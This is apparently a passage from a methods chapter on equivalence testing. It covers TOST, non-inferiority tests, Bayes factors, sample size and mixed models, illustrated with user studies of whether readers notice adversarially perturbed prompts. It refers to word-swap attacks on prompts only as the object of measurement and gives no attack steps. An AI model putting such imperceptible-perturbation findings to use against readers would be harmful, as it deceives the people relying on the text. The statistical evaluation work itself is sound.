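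Typical effect sizes from a research field have a related problem, because they describe the effects researchers have found, not how large an effect must be to matter. Isager and Fitzgerald call such benchmarks relatively weak and advise against using Jacob Cohen's general-purpose labels "small", "medium" and "large". Copying the margin from an earlier user study is no better unless that study justified it for the same measure and kind of attacker.

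Basing the margin on the sample size that the budget allows is even more convenient. Lakens suggested that psychologists without a better basis could use the smallest margin that their sample can test with adequate power. With 100 participants per group, 80 percent power and no true difference, that margin is 0.414 standard deviations. For a noticing rate of 10 percent, this is about 12 points, so a rate more than twice as high could still count as equivalent. With 20 participants per group, the margin exceeds 0.9 standard deviations, or about 28 points.

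Basing the margin on the sample size a researcher can afford rewards weak studies, in much the same way as treating a non-significant result as proof that people don't notice the changes. Lakens argues that an extremely wide margin at least shows how little a small study can rule out. That's true if readers see the margin, but many will only see the word "equivalent". It's more useful to choose the margin on other grounds and then calculate whether the budget is large enough to test it.

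### Raw and standardized margins

A margin given only as a number, such as 0.5 or 0.2, means little without its unit.

| Unit | What a margin of 0.5 allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points on a seven-point rating | Half a scale point | Average clarity falls from 5.5 to 5.0 |
| Standardized effect | Half a standard deviation | If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, clarity falls from 5.5 to 4.75 |
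| Share of people answering "yes" | 50 percentage points | The noticing rate rises from 10 to 60 percent |

A researcher who codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, then applies a raw margin of 0.5 to every survey question, is using the margin in the last row, even though nobody would choose it deliberately.

Lakens converts a standardized margin to raw units by multiplying it by the standard deviation. For a yes/no answer, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. When 10 percent say yes, the standard deviation is 0.30, so a margin of 0.5 becomes 15 percentage points and a margin of 0.2 becomes 6.

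That calculation uses only the base text's standard deviation, but other conversions are just as defensible. One uses the pooled standard deviation of both groups, which grows as the perturbed text's noticing rate rises towards 50 percent. Another treats the margin as a difference in d'.

| Conversion, at a base rate of 10% | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for the base text | 6 points | 15 points |
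| Pooled standard deviation | 7 points | 19 points |
| Difference in d' | 4 points | 12 points |

A paper that gives only a standardized margin for a noticing rate therefore doesn't make clear whether the margin is 12 or 19 percentage points. The size in points also depends on the base rate. By the first method, a margin of 0.5 is about 5 points if 1 percent of readers object to the base text, and 25 points if half of them do.

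Standardized margins have another disadvantage when the aim is to show that people don't notice. If some participants click at random, the standard deviation of the ratings might rise from 1.0 to 1.5 points. A margin of half a standard deviation would then grow from 0.5 to 0.75 points, while the random answers would shrink the measured difference between the texts. A raw margin would stay the same, although the difference would still shrink. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* also recommends raw margins because estimating the standard deviation from the same data biases the test, though usually only slightly.

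Mistakes can also occur when converting the margin from standard deviations to scale points. In his worked example, Lakens converts 0.48 standard deviations to 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, but with the standard deviation he uses, 0.894, the result should be 0.43. The apparent error doesn't change his conclusion, because data that showed equivalence within the narrower margin would also show it within the wider one.

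Raw points are hard to compare across scales of different lengths, so Anvari and Lakens recommend also reporting the difference as a percentage of the scale's possible range. Half a point is 8.3 percent of the range on a seven-point scale (1 to 7) and 12.5 percent on a five-point scale (1 to 5).

### When one side is enough

A claim that readers won't object to an alteration fails only if they object more often than the margin allows, since fewer objections would help the attacker. A one-sided margin is therefore enough, and the study becomes a non-inferiority test. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which this test needs 70 participants per group instead of 88. When the base rate is low, the lower margin may be impossible to cross anyway, since a noticing rate of 10 percent cannot fall by 15 points.

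A claim that two versions are indistinguishable needs a margin in both directions. If readers rate the perturbed prompt a full point clearer than the base text, or flag 20 percent of base texts and 8 percent of perturbed ones, they have responded to the change, even though they have no complaint about it. This can easily happen when the base text is clumsy and the program's replacement words happen to improve it. That result would suit an attacker, but the two versions would not be equivalent.

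The margin doesn't have to be equally wide on both sides of zero. A researcher might allow a larger rise in liking than a fall, because people complain about bad prompts and simply use good ones. Isager and Fitzgerald's three-sided procedure suits this situation because it distinguishes results clearly below the lower margin, results clearly above the upper margin, equivalent results and inconclusive ones. As with the margin itself, the researcher has to decide in advance which sides to test. Otherwise, someone who finds that readers strongly prefer the perturbed text can switch to a one-sided test and report only that it was no worse.

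### The objection that every margin is arbitrary

Even a careful researcher may be unable to justify a margin of 3 points rather than 2 or 4. In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) regard this as a reason to stop treating equivalence as a yes/no test. In a shorter article, they argue that if no natural margin exists, no expert or convention can create one. A wide margin makes a finding of equivalence weak, and a narrow one may require an impractical amount of data.

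They propose reporting the smallest margin the data would support. For a two-sided margin, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 percent interval. The four imaginary console studies, with 10, 20, 100 and 400 readers per prompt, would support margins of about 49, 40, 29 and 5 points. The two smallest studies could both have reported "no significant difference", but margins of 49 and 40 points would not convince readers of equivalence.

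The idea goes back to the 1970s, and it has critics. Campbell and Gustafson object that a test at this margin always succeeds, because the margin comes from the same data. Ng pointed out that an identical repeat of the study would support the same margin only about half the time. Both are right that a number taken from the data cannot be the margin of a test, but it can be an upper bound on the true difference. The true difference will be smaller than the bound in at least 95 percent of studies, and Koobs and Koning argue that this guarantee is more useful to someone making a decision. A service can compare the bound with the difference it can tolerate, instead of accepting the researcher's opinion of what is negligible. If the bound is 4.6 points, a service that can tolerate 10 extra complaints per 100 readers can rely on it, while one that can tolerate only 3 needs more evidence.

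The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance. Trying 80, 90 and 95 percent and reporting whichever gives the most pleasing bound would break it. (Koobs and Koning also develop a version that permits such browsing, at the price of a weaker kind of guarantee.)

A prespecified margin is still useful when a study reports the bound, because without one, a researcher who finds a bound of 12 points can decide afterwards that 12 points is negligible. In an example that Campbell and Gustafson quote, European regulators say that a company whose interval fits comfortably inside the prespecified limits may report the narrower range, but it may not widen the limits to fit a disappointing interval. A study of altered prompts can follow the same rule by testing the margin it announced and publishing the interval and the bound beside the test result. The margin also belongs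 in the abstract, as Lakens recommends, because "equivalent to within 3 percentage points" is a much stronger claim than "equivalent to within 30".

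## Running the equivalence test

Suppose 150 readers rate the clarity of the base console prompt on a seven-point scale, and 150 other readers rate the perturbed prompt. The averages are 5.60 and 5.48, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in both groups. An ordinary test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.42, so the study hasn't shown that the perturbed prompt is less clear. It has shown that the two prompts are equally clear if the researcher chose an equivalence margin of 0.4 points in advance, but not if the chosen margin was 0.3.

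### Two null hypotheses instead of one

A claim of equivalence says that the true difference, among readers in general, lies between −M and +M, where M is the margin. The claim can be false in two ways, and TOST tests each of them separately:

- The lower null hypothesis is that the true difference is −M or less, so readers find the perturbed prompt less clear by an amount that matters.
- The upper null hypothesis is that the true difference is +M or more, so they find it clearer by an amount that matters.

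The researcher can declare equivalence only after rejecting both.

The calculation is a small change to the ordinary t-test. Let D be the observed difference, perturbed minus base, which is −0.12 here. The standard error measures how much D would typically vary by chance from one study to the next:

SE = 1.3 × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.1501.

The ordinary test divides D by the standard error, which measures how far the result is from zero. TOST measures how far it is from each end of the margin. With a margin of 0.4, that gives

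t(lower) = (D + M) / SE = (−0.12 + 0.40) / 0.1501 = 1.87

t(upper) = (D − M) / SE = (−0.12 − 0.40) / 0.1501 = −3.46.

The one-sided p-values are about 0.03 and 0.0003. Both are below 0.05, so the two prompts are equivalent to within 0.4 points. With a margin of 0.3, t(lower) falls to 1.20 and its p-value rises to 0.12, so the researcher can't rule out a drop of 0.3 points and can't declare equivalence.

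By convention, papers report only the larger of the two p-values, because if it is significant, the smaller one is too. A full report might read: "Readers rated the perturbed prompt 0.12 points less clear (90% interval −0.37 to +0.13), which is equivalent to within 0.4 points, t(298) = 1.87, p = 0.03."

This version of the test assumes that ratings vary equally in both groups. Lakens recommends Welch's version by default when the groups differ in size. It replaces the standard error with √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations, and adjusts the degrees of freedom to match.

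### Why two tests at 5 percent make a 90 percent interval

With 150 readers per group, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs a t-value of at least 1.65. The lower test therefore succeeds when

(D + M) / SE ≥ 1.65, which is the same as D − 1.65 × SE ≥ −M,

and the upper test succeeds when

(D − M) / SE ≤ −1.65, which is the same as D + 1.65 × SE ≤ M.

So both tests succeed exactly when the range D ± 1.65 × SE fits between −M and +M. This range is the 90 percent confidence interval, because it leaves out 5 percent at each end. In the example it runs from −0.37 to +0.13, so it fits inside a margin of 0.4 but not 0.3.

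Although the equivalence test combines two tests that each have a 5 percent chance of error, its chance of falsely declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent, not 10. The true difference can't be both below −M and above +M, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false declaration requires rejecting that one, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, and having to reject the other as well can only make the error rarer. The error rate reaches 5 percent only when the true difference is exactly on the margin, and it falls as the difference grows.

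The procedure comes from drug research, where companies had to show that two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount to the body. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compared it with the "power approach" then in use, in which researchers declared two formulations equivalent if a test found no significant difference and the study had an estimated 80 percent power to detect a difference that mattered.

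The power approach can have a higher error rate than TOST, but it still appeals to people because it seems to answer the objection that a non-significant result may come from a weak study. Suppose a study has 166 readers per prompt, which gives it about 80 percent power to detect a drop of 0.4 points in the console ratings. If the true drop is exactly 0.4, one study in five will produce a non-significant result and lead the researcher to declare the prompts equivalent, which is four times the error rate that TOST allows. The power approach also works poorly for very large studies. With 10,000 readers per prompt, any observed difference above about 0.04 points is significant, so the researcher couldn't declare equivalence even when the difference is too small to matter.

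### When the answer is yes or no

The same logic works for noticing rates. Suppose that 9 of 150 readers (6 percent) say that something stood out in the base prompt, and 15 of 150 others (10 percent) say so about the perturbed prompt. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 150 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 150) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The 90 percent interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 3.1, or about −1 to +9 points. The noticing rates are equivalent with a margin of 10 points (p = 0.03) but not with a margin of 5 (p = 0.37). Fisher's test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.29, so a paper that reported only significance could not distinguish these two conclusions.

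Noticing rates are often close to zero, where this simple interval is unreliable. If nobody in two groups of 20 readers reports noticing anything, both standard errors are zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The prompts would then pass the test with any margin, even though only 40 people took part. Newcombe's method, which combines a separate interval for each group, gives −12 to +12 points for the same data. Miettinen and Nurminen's score interval is another good choice, and Farrington and Manning's test provides matching p-values.

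For the study with 150 readers per prompt, both of the better intervals run from about −1.2 to +9.4 points, so the verdicts stay the same. If the perturbed prompt had drawn 16 complaints, one more than it did, the upper end of the interval would have been 9.9 points by the simple formula and 10.1 by Newcombe's method, so only the simple formula would have supported equivalence at 10 points. The researcher should therefore specify the method in advance, along with the margin.

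### What a rank test compares

The t-test assumes that the step from 5 to 6 on a rating scale means as much to a reader as the step from 2 to 3, but nobody knows whether it does. With 150 readers per group this is often an acceptable simplification, and it lets researchers state the margin in scale points, which people understand. Researchers who don't want to make the assumption often use the Mann–Whitney test, which relies only on the order of the ratings.

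The Mann–Whitney test pairs every reader of the perturbed prompt with every reader of the base prompt and counts how often the perturbed prompt gets the higher rating, with ties counting as half. If neither prompt tends to get higher ratings, the result is 50 percent. The natural margin for an equivalence test is therefore a range of percentages, such as 40 to 60.

That range doesn't convert to scale points at a fixed rate. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, an average drop of 0.4 points corresponds to a result of about 41 percent. If everyone instead gives the base prompt a 6, while 60 percent of readers give the perturbed prompt a 6 and 40 percent give it a 5, the average also drops by 0.4 points. In that case the perturbed prompt never wins and ties 60 percent of the time, so the result is 30 percent.

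Software can also run the test with a margin in scale points, by adding the margin to every rating in one group before comparing ranks, and then subtracting it for the second test. This works for continuous measurements such as reading times. On a scale with whole-number ratings, though, adding 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to a 5 always produces a value that ranks above a 5 and below a 6. Any margin above 0 and below 1, including half a point, therefore gives exactly the same p-value.

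Lin and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney version of TOST with the same margin of 0.5 for seven-point ratings, five-point ratings and yes/no answers, but did not state its unit. They write that they chose it "for 80% power", which suggests they meant half a standard deviation. According to a table in Lakens' primer, a test with that margin needs 70 participants per group for 80 percent power, and their groups had about 70 each. If the software instead treated 0.5 as half a scale point, a margin of 0.9 would have given identical results for the ratings.

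**Ordinal regression** is a better choice when the margin has to mean something concrete or when the analysis has to account for other influences, such as differences between texts. The most common version, the proportional-odds model, estimates how much the alteration multiplies the odds of a low rating:

log odds(rating is k or lower) = θₖ + β × (1 for the perturbed prompt, 0 for the base prompt).

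Each θₖ sets how common ratings up to k are for the base prompt, so the model does not assume equal steps between ratings. The odds ratio is e^β. Suppose 20 percent of readers rate the base prompt 4 or lower, which is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, which corresponds to 27 percent of readers. If the researcher considers an extra 7 readers in 100 negligible, the margins for the odds ratio can be 1.5 and 1/1.5, or 0.67. The ratings are equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the odds ratio lies entirely between these margins.

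The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same wherever the scale is split into low and high ratings. This assumption fails when an alteration raises some readers' ratings and lowers others'. Suppose everyone gives the base prompt a 5, but half the readers give the perturbed prompt a 3 and half give it a 7. The average is still 5 and the Mann–Whitney result is still 50 percent, so with enough readers the prompts would pass both equivalence tests even though no reader rated them the same. A paper should therefore show how many readers chose each point on the scale.

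### Testing one side only

A non-inferiority test drops one of the equivalence test's two null hypotheses. When the outcome is the noticing rate, the remaining hypothesis is that the perturbed text raises it by the margin or more, so the researcher checks only the upper end of the confidence interval. When the outcome is clarity, the researcher checks only the lower end, because an increase in clarity is not a problem.

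In both worked examples, the non-inferiority test leads to the same conclusion as TOST, because the end of the interval that matters for non-inferiority is also the end closer to the margin. The conclusions can differ when readers prefer the perturbed text. If the perturbed prompt had averaged 5.85 instead of 5.48, the interval would run from 0.00 to +0.50. With a margin of 0.4, the researcher could conclude that the perturbed prompt is non-inferior in clarity, but not that the two prompts are equivalent.

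Lin and colleagues found that participants were significantly more satisfied with answers to the perturbed parcel-delivery prompt, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers count this in the attack's favour. The result supports a claim that users won't object, but not a claim that they cannot tell the two versions apart.

Lakens gives an example in which one of the two one-sided tests would have been enough. An earlier study had reported that people exposed to organic food made much harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 participants found average judgements of 5.25 without exposure to organic food and 5.22 with it, and both one-sided tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004). Lakens notes that the researchers could have run only the test against an effect in the direction of harsher judgements, because the original claim concerned only that direction.

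Drug regulators usually require a non-inferiority test to use an error rate of 2.5 percent instead of 5, which is the same as checking one end of a 95 percent interval. By that standard, the noticing example fails with a margin of 10 points, because the upper end of the simple interval moves from 9.1 to 10.1. Either convention is defensible, provided the researcher picks one before collecting data.

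### Four combinations of results

Researchers can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data, and each can succeed or fail. The following imaginary studies all use the clarity scale, a standard deviation of 1.3 and a margin of 0.4 points.

| Readers per prompt | Difference in points | p-value, difference test | 90% interval | p-value, equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
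| 150 | −0.12 | 0.42 | −0.37 to +0.13 | 0.03 | Equivalent, no difference found |
| 150 | −0.50 | 0.001 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.75 | Different, not shown to be negligible |
| 1,000 | −0.20 | below 0.001 | −0.30 to −0.10 | below 0.001 | Different, but negligibly |
| 40 | −0.12 | 0.68 | −0.60 to +0.36 | 0.17 | Undecided |

In the study with 1,000 readers per prompt, the loss of clarity is real but smaller than the margin. Researchers could accurately describe this loss as detectable and negligible, but they could not say that the alteration has no effect on clarity.

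Someone who reads only the difference tests would group this study with the one that found a drop of half a point, although it is much more like the one that found a drop of 0.12. *Conditional equivalence testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) makes the same point about results that are "significant yet not meaningful". Such results can be closer to a finding of equivalence than to a large effect, so a report should give the interval alongside the verdict.

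### A failed equivalence test is not a difference

A failed equivalence test means only that the study couldn't rule out a difference as large as the margin. With 40 readers per prompt, the interval runs from −0.60 to +0.36, which includes a serious loss of clarity, no change, and a modest improvement. A critic of an attack therefore can't cite the failed test as proof that readers found the perturbed prompt less clear, just as a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect.

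This study could not have shown equivalence. With 40 readers per prompt, the 90 percent interval extends 0.48 points on either side of the observed difference, so it would not fit inside a margin of 0.4 points even if the two averages were identical. Before running a study, a researcher should check that half the expected width of the interval is well below the margin.

The "optimal test" can succeed in this situation. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, recommend it for very small samples. It ignores the direction of the difference and calculates how often a study would find two averages this close together if the true difference were as large as the margin. If that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, the researcher declares equivalence. In their example with groups of 40 and 26, TOST gives a p-value of 0.054 and the optimal test gives 0.013. With groups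 of 100 and 260, the two p-values are nearly identical.

For the clarity study with 40 readers per prompt, the optimal test would declare equivalence if the averages differed by less than about 0.05 points, while keeping the error rate at 5 percent. But the 90 percent interval would still extend almost half a point in both directions, and few people would accept that as equivalence. Lakens also thinks the small gain in power from newer tests does not justify the added complexity. Another reason to prefer TOST for claims that an alteration is invisible is that a tiny study of ratings can hardly ever pass it.

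### Testing equivalence only after finding no difference

Some researchers run the equivalence test only if the difference test is not significant, which Campbell and Gustafson call conditional equivalence testing. In their procedure, the researcher first tests for a difference and, if it is significant, reports a positive result and stops. Otherwise, the researcher runs TOST and reports a negative result if TOST shows equivalence or an inconclusive result if it doesn't.

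Running the difference test first does not make false claims of equivalence more likely. The data must still pass TOST, which happens at most 5 percent of the time when the true difference is as large as the margin. Also requiring a non-significant difference test can only lower that rate. The TOST p-value keeps its ordinary meaning because its calculation does not use the result of the first test.

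This procedure never checks whether a significant difference is negligible, so it would simply classify the study with 1,000 readers per prompt as positive. Reporting both tests and the interval every time avoids this problem and takes no more work.

Campbell and Gustafson designed the scheme as a publishing policy. A journal would review the plan and the margin before data collection, and promise to publish the study if the result was positive or negative. This would reverse the usual incentive to run weak studies. They imagine a researcher who runs 20 studies of eight people each on an effect that doesn't exist. The chance that at least one gives a publishable false positive is about 64 percent. If the researcher put the same 160 people into one study, with a margin of half a standard deviation, the chance of a publishable result would be about 98 percent, and that result would nearly always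 be correct.

That 98 percent depends on the lenient 10 percent error rate that Campbell and Gustafson allow for equivalence in their examples. They reason that a false claim of equivalence may do less harm than a false claim of a difference. In a study meant to show that readers do not notice an attack, a false claim of equivalence is the more serious error, so the rate should stay at 5 percent.

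Lin and colleagues followed the conditional order, running an equivalence test wherever the difference test was not significant. They reported equivalence for 42 of 48 comparisons. The order can't have inflated that number and may have lowered it, since some of the significant differences could also have been within the margin. A more serious concern is that they did not preregister the equivalence tests, as they acknowledge. Deciding late to run such a test does little harm in itself, but it usually means choosing the margin late too.

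### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference is before anyone has seen the data. It then uses the data to update the prior into a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that the true difference is negligible, which a p-value does not.

If the prior treats all differences in clarity as equally plausible, the posterior for the first worked example is a bell curve centred on −0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The probability that the true difference is within 0.4 points of zero is then about 97 percent, and the probability that it is within 0.3 points is about 88 percent. The probability of a drop of 0.4 points or more is about 3 percent, the same as the p-value from the lower test. *A Comparison of the Bayesian Posterior Probability and the Frequentist p-Value* (2025)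 proposes a form of TOST that uses posterior probabilities alongside p-values.

The **region of practical equivalence** (ROPE) is another name for the equivalence margin, the range of differences that the researcher considers negligible. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (Kruschke, 2018) compares this region with the highest density interval (HDI), the range of most plausible values, which by convention contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts that the difference is negligible. If all of it lies outside, the researcher rejects that conclusion. If the two partly overlap, the question stays open.

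In the clarity example, the 95 percent HDI runs from −0.42 to +0.18. Its lower end falls just outside the margin of 0.4, so this rule leaves the question undecided, although the same data passed TOST for equivalence. The results differ only because this rule uses a 95 percent interval and TOST uses a 90 percent interval.

**A Bayes factor** measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. For equivalence, the hypotheses are that the true difference lies inside the margin and that it lies outside. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows that the factor can be computed from the output of standard Bayesian software. The calculation compares the odds that the difference is inside the margin before and after the data:

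Bayes factor = posterior odds of "inside" / prior odds of "inside".

A flat prior won't work because it spreads its probability over an endless range, leaving almost none inside the margin. Psychologists often use a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with a scale of 0.707 standard deviations. For the clarity ratings, this prior assigns a 50% probability to the two prompts differing by more than 0.92 points, which is a large difference to expect from swapping three words.

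| Margin | Prior probability of "inside" | Posterior probability | Bayes factor | p-value from TOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 26% | 97% | about 105 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 points | 20% | 89% | about 34 | 0.12 |

Researchers often treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. By this convention, the study provides strong evidence for equivalence with a margin of 0.3, although TOST did not establish equivalence at that margin.

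### Do Bayes factors outperform TOST?

In a simulation study, *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the HDI with a ROPE, and the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor was best at detecting equivalence, particularly in small samples, where the other two could hardly ever declare it. They recommended that researchers rely more on Bayes factors to test for equivalence.

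Campbell and Gustafson replied that the comparison was unfair because the methods had different error rates. A test that declares equivalence more readily will detect more true equivalence, but will also declare equivalence falsely more often. In the original simulations, the Bayes factor wrongly declared equivalence more than 60 percent of the time with the usual thresholds and a margin of 0.1 standard deviations.

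They repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, after adjusting the Bayesian methods so that each declared equivalence falsely at most 5 percent of the time. The advantage disappeared, with the Bayes factor, the HDI method and the optimal test performing almost identically and TOST falling behind only when samples or margins were small. Keeping the Bayes factor's false declarations to 5 percent required thresholds from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. The usual 95 percent HDI was too strict and had to be loosened to intervals containing between 34 and 94 percent of the posterior probability.

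Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, answered that these results have little bearing on how people use the methods. Researchers use the customary thresholds without calibrating them, so they get the differences found in the original comparison.

That is a fair description of practice but a poor argument for using Bayes factors to support a claim of invisibility. Suppose only 20 readers rate each console prompt and the averages are identical. With a margin of 0.4 points and the same Cauchy prior, the Bayes factor is more than 7 in favour of equivalence. If the averages differed by 0.39 points, the Bayes factor would still be close to 4. A researcher with a threshold of 3 would therefore declare equivalence more than half the time when the true difference was exactly at the margin. With the standard deviation of 1.3 used here, a researcher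 using TOST could not declare equivalence in a study this small even if the averages were identical, because the 90 percent interval would extend about 0.7 points in each direction.

Göppert, Meyen and Franz (2024), in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support*, reached a similar view by a different method. They found that Bayes factors for interval hypotheses are biased towards equivalence, while the HDI with a ROPE and its confidence-interval counterpart are not.

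Campbell and Gustafson explain that a Bayes factor with a suitable threshold minimises the average loss from errors, if true differences vary as the prior describes. TOST instead limits the worst-case error rate. Minimising the average loss is reasonable for someone who screens many alterations and trusts the prior. It is less suitable when the person claiming equivalence also picks the prior and benefits from the finding, because a prior that favours large differences makes a small observed difference look like strong evidence for equivalence.

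Researchers who still prefer a Bayes factor can calibrate its threshold before collecting data. They simulate thousands of studies in which the true difference equals the margin, then find the threshold that the Bayes factor exceeds in no more than 5 percent of them. For 100 readers per group, a margin of 0.3 standard deviations and the same Cauchy prior, Campbell and Gustafson's threshold was 58, compared with the usual 3 or 10.

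## Sample size, variation between texts, and several outcomes at once

The clarity study, with 150 readers per prompt, showed equivalence to within 0.4 points, but a study of that size would show this only about 69 percent of the time, even if readers in general found the two prompts exactly equally clear. It would have needed 181 readers per prompt for the customary 80 percent power.

When the true difference is zero, the approximate number of readers in each group is

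n = 2σ² × (z(α) + z(β/2))² / M²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and M is the margin. The risk of falsely declaring equivalence, α, is 5 percent, which gives a z of 1.645. The risk of missing true equivalence, β, is 20 percent at 80 percent power. A study can fail at either end of the margin, so the formula splits β in half, and the z for 10 percent is 1.282. With these values, n is about 17.1 × (σ/M)², so halving the margin quadruples the number of readers.

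| Margin | Readers per group, 80% power | Readers per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69 | 87 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 191 | 241 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 429 | 542 |
| 10 points, noticing rate of 10% | 155 | 195 |
| 5 points, noticing rate of 10% | 617 | 780 |

An equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,713 readers per group for 80 percent power. Lakens expects that usually only a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, will have enough data for margins this narrow.

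The last two rows use a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which assumes that 10 percent of readers find the base text odd. If the rate is actually 20 percent, a 10-point margin requires 275 readers per group, and a study with 155 per group has a power of only about 42 percent. A pilot study is an inexpensive way to estimate the rate before choosing the sample size.

A non-inferiority test checks only one bound, so β is not split between two bounds and its z-value falls to 0.842. With a 5-point margin and a noticing rate of 10 percent, the test needs 446 readers per group, compared with 617 for an equivalence test.

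In a forced-choice study, the claim might be that readers pick the altered text less than 55 percent of the time. If they are really guessing, showing this with 80 percent power takes

0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 619 trials.

The trials have to be independent. If 31 readers each judge 20 pairs, they produce 620 trials, but some readers are better at the task and some pairs are easier, so those trials contain less information than 620 trials that each used a different reader and a different pair.

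### Planning for a difference that is not quite zero

Assuming a true difference of exactly zero is optimistic for an attack that swaps words. The next table shows what happens to the clarity study (standard deviation 1.3, margin 0.4 points) if the perturbed prompt is a little less clear.

| True drop in clarity | Power with 181 readers per prompt | Readers per prompt for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
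| 0 | 80% | 181 |
| 0.1 points | 69% | 237 |
| 0.2 points | 42% | 523 |
| 0.3 points | 18% | 2,090 |
| 0.4 points | 5% | No number is enough |

If the true drop is 0.2 points, the study will probably be inconclusive, even though that drop is well within what the researcher has declared negligible. The number of readers needed depends on the distance between the true difference and the margin, and that distance is half what it would be if the true difference were zero.

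The same is true of noticing rates. If the alteration raises the rate from 10 to 13 percent, 155 readers per group give a power of about 59 percent with a 10-point margin, and 80 percent power requires about 258 per group. A researcher should therefore calculate the sample size for the largest difference that seems likely, rather than for a difference of zero. Lakens' formula does not cover nonzero differences, so the researcher has to try different sample sizes until the power is high enough, which software can do quickly.

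### Texts are a sample too

All these figures assume that readers are the only source of chance variation. That is correct if the claim concerns one prompt. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether people notice the swaps in the console prompt can answer that question by recruiting more readers.

Most papers make the broader claim that readers do not notice what an attack method produces. The prompts in the study are a sample of all the prompts the method could have produced, just as the readers are a sample of all possible readers. If a thousand people read the same three prompts, the study provides excellent evidence about those three but very little about other prompts the method could produce.

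In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark warned that his colleagues were generalising from a few words to language as a whole, using statistics that only allowed for differences between people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the warning to photographs of faces and other materials in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). A factor is random in this sense if a study includes only a sample of its possible values and the conclusion is meant to cover the rest too.

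Researchers still often use small samples of stimuli. A later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), cites a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would doubt a brain-scanning study that compared five very different people with five others, yet many accept equally small samples of stimuli.

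Judd and colleagues worry mainly about false claims that a difference exists. In an equivalence test, the same mistake produces false claims that alterations are invisible, and the calculation below shows that the error rate can be very high.

### A model with readers and texts

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of the alteration while allowing both readers and texts to vary. Suppose that readers judge several pairs of prompts in a counterbalanced design, so nobody sees both versions of the same pair. The model for reader i and pair j is

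ratingᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + pᵢ + qᵢxᵢⱼ + tⱼ + uⱼxᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where x is +½ for a perturbed text and −½ for a base text.

- β₀ is the overall average rating.
- β₁ is the average difference between perturbed and base texts. It is the number that the equivalence test is about.
- pᵢ is how generous reader i is in general, and qᵢ is how much more or less than average this reader reacts to alterations.
- tⱼ is how clear pair j is in general, and uⱼ is how much more or less than average the alteration affects this pair.
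- eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as a passing mood or a slip of the mouse.

The effects of individual readers and texts (p, q, t and u) are called random effects, and β₁ is a fixed effect. In R, a free statistics program, the lme4 package fits the model with the command `lmer(rating ~ x + (x | reader) + (x | pair))`.

The equivalence test then works as before, with the estimate of β₁ as the observed difference and the model's standard error in place of the simple one. Suppose that 50 readers judge 20 pairs, and the model estimates β₁ at −0.10 with a standard error of 0.147 and 29 degrees of freedom. With a margin of 0.4,

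t(lower) = (−0.10 + 0.40) / 0.147 = 2.04

t(upper) = (−0.10 − 0.40) / 0.147 = −3.40.

The larger p-value is about 0.025, so the perturbed texts are equivalent in clarity to the base texts. The 90 percent interval runs from −0.35 to +0.15. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to test whether people notice adversarial changes to photographs.

Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes β₁ half the difference between them. A researcher who uses this coding has to halve the margin too, or an announced margin of 0.4 points will allow a difference of 0.8. Software defaults can also spoil the result. One function for lmer models listed on RDocumentation defaults to a 95 percent interval and a margin chosen automatically from the data, so the researcher needs to set both by hand.

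Adjusting the standard error for repeated answers from the same reader is also not enough. *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) explains that if the effect of interest varies across both readers and items, grouping the data by only one of them is inadequate.

For yes/no answers, the logistic version of the model estimates an odds ratio. A rise from 10 to 20 percent across the whole population corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.25. The model's ratio applies to a given reader and text, and is usually further from 1 than the population ratio. If the margin is in percentage points, the researcher should use the model to calculate the average noticing rate for each version and test the difference between the two averages.

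### When more readers stop helping

For the counterbalanced design, the formulas in Judd and colleagues' review give this standard error for β₁, rewritten here for the ±½ coding:

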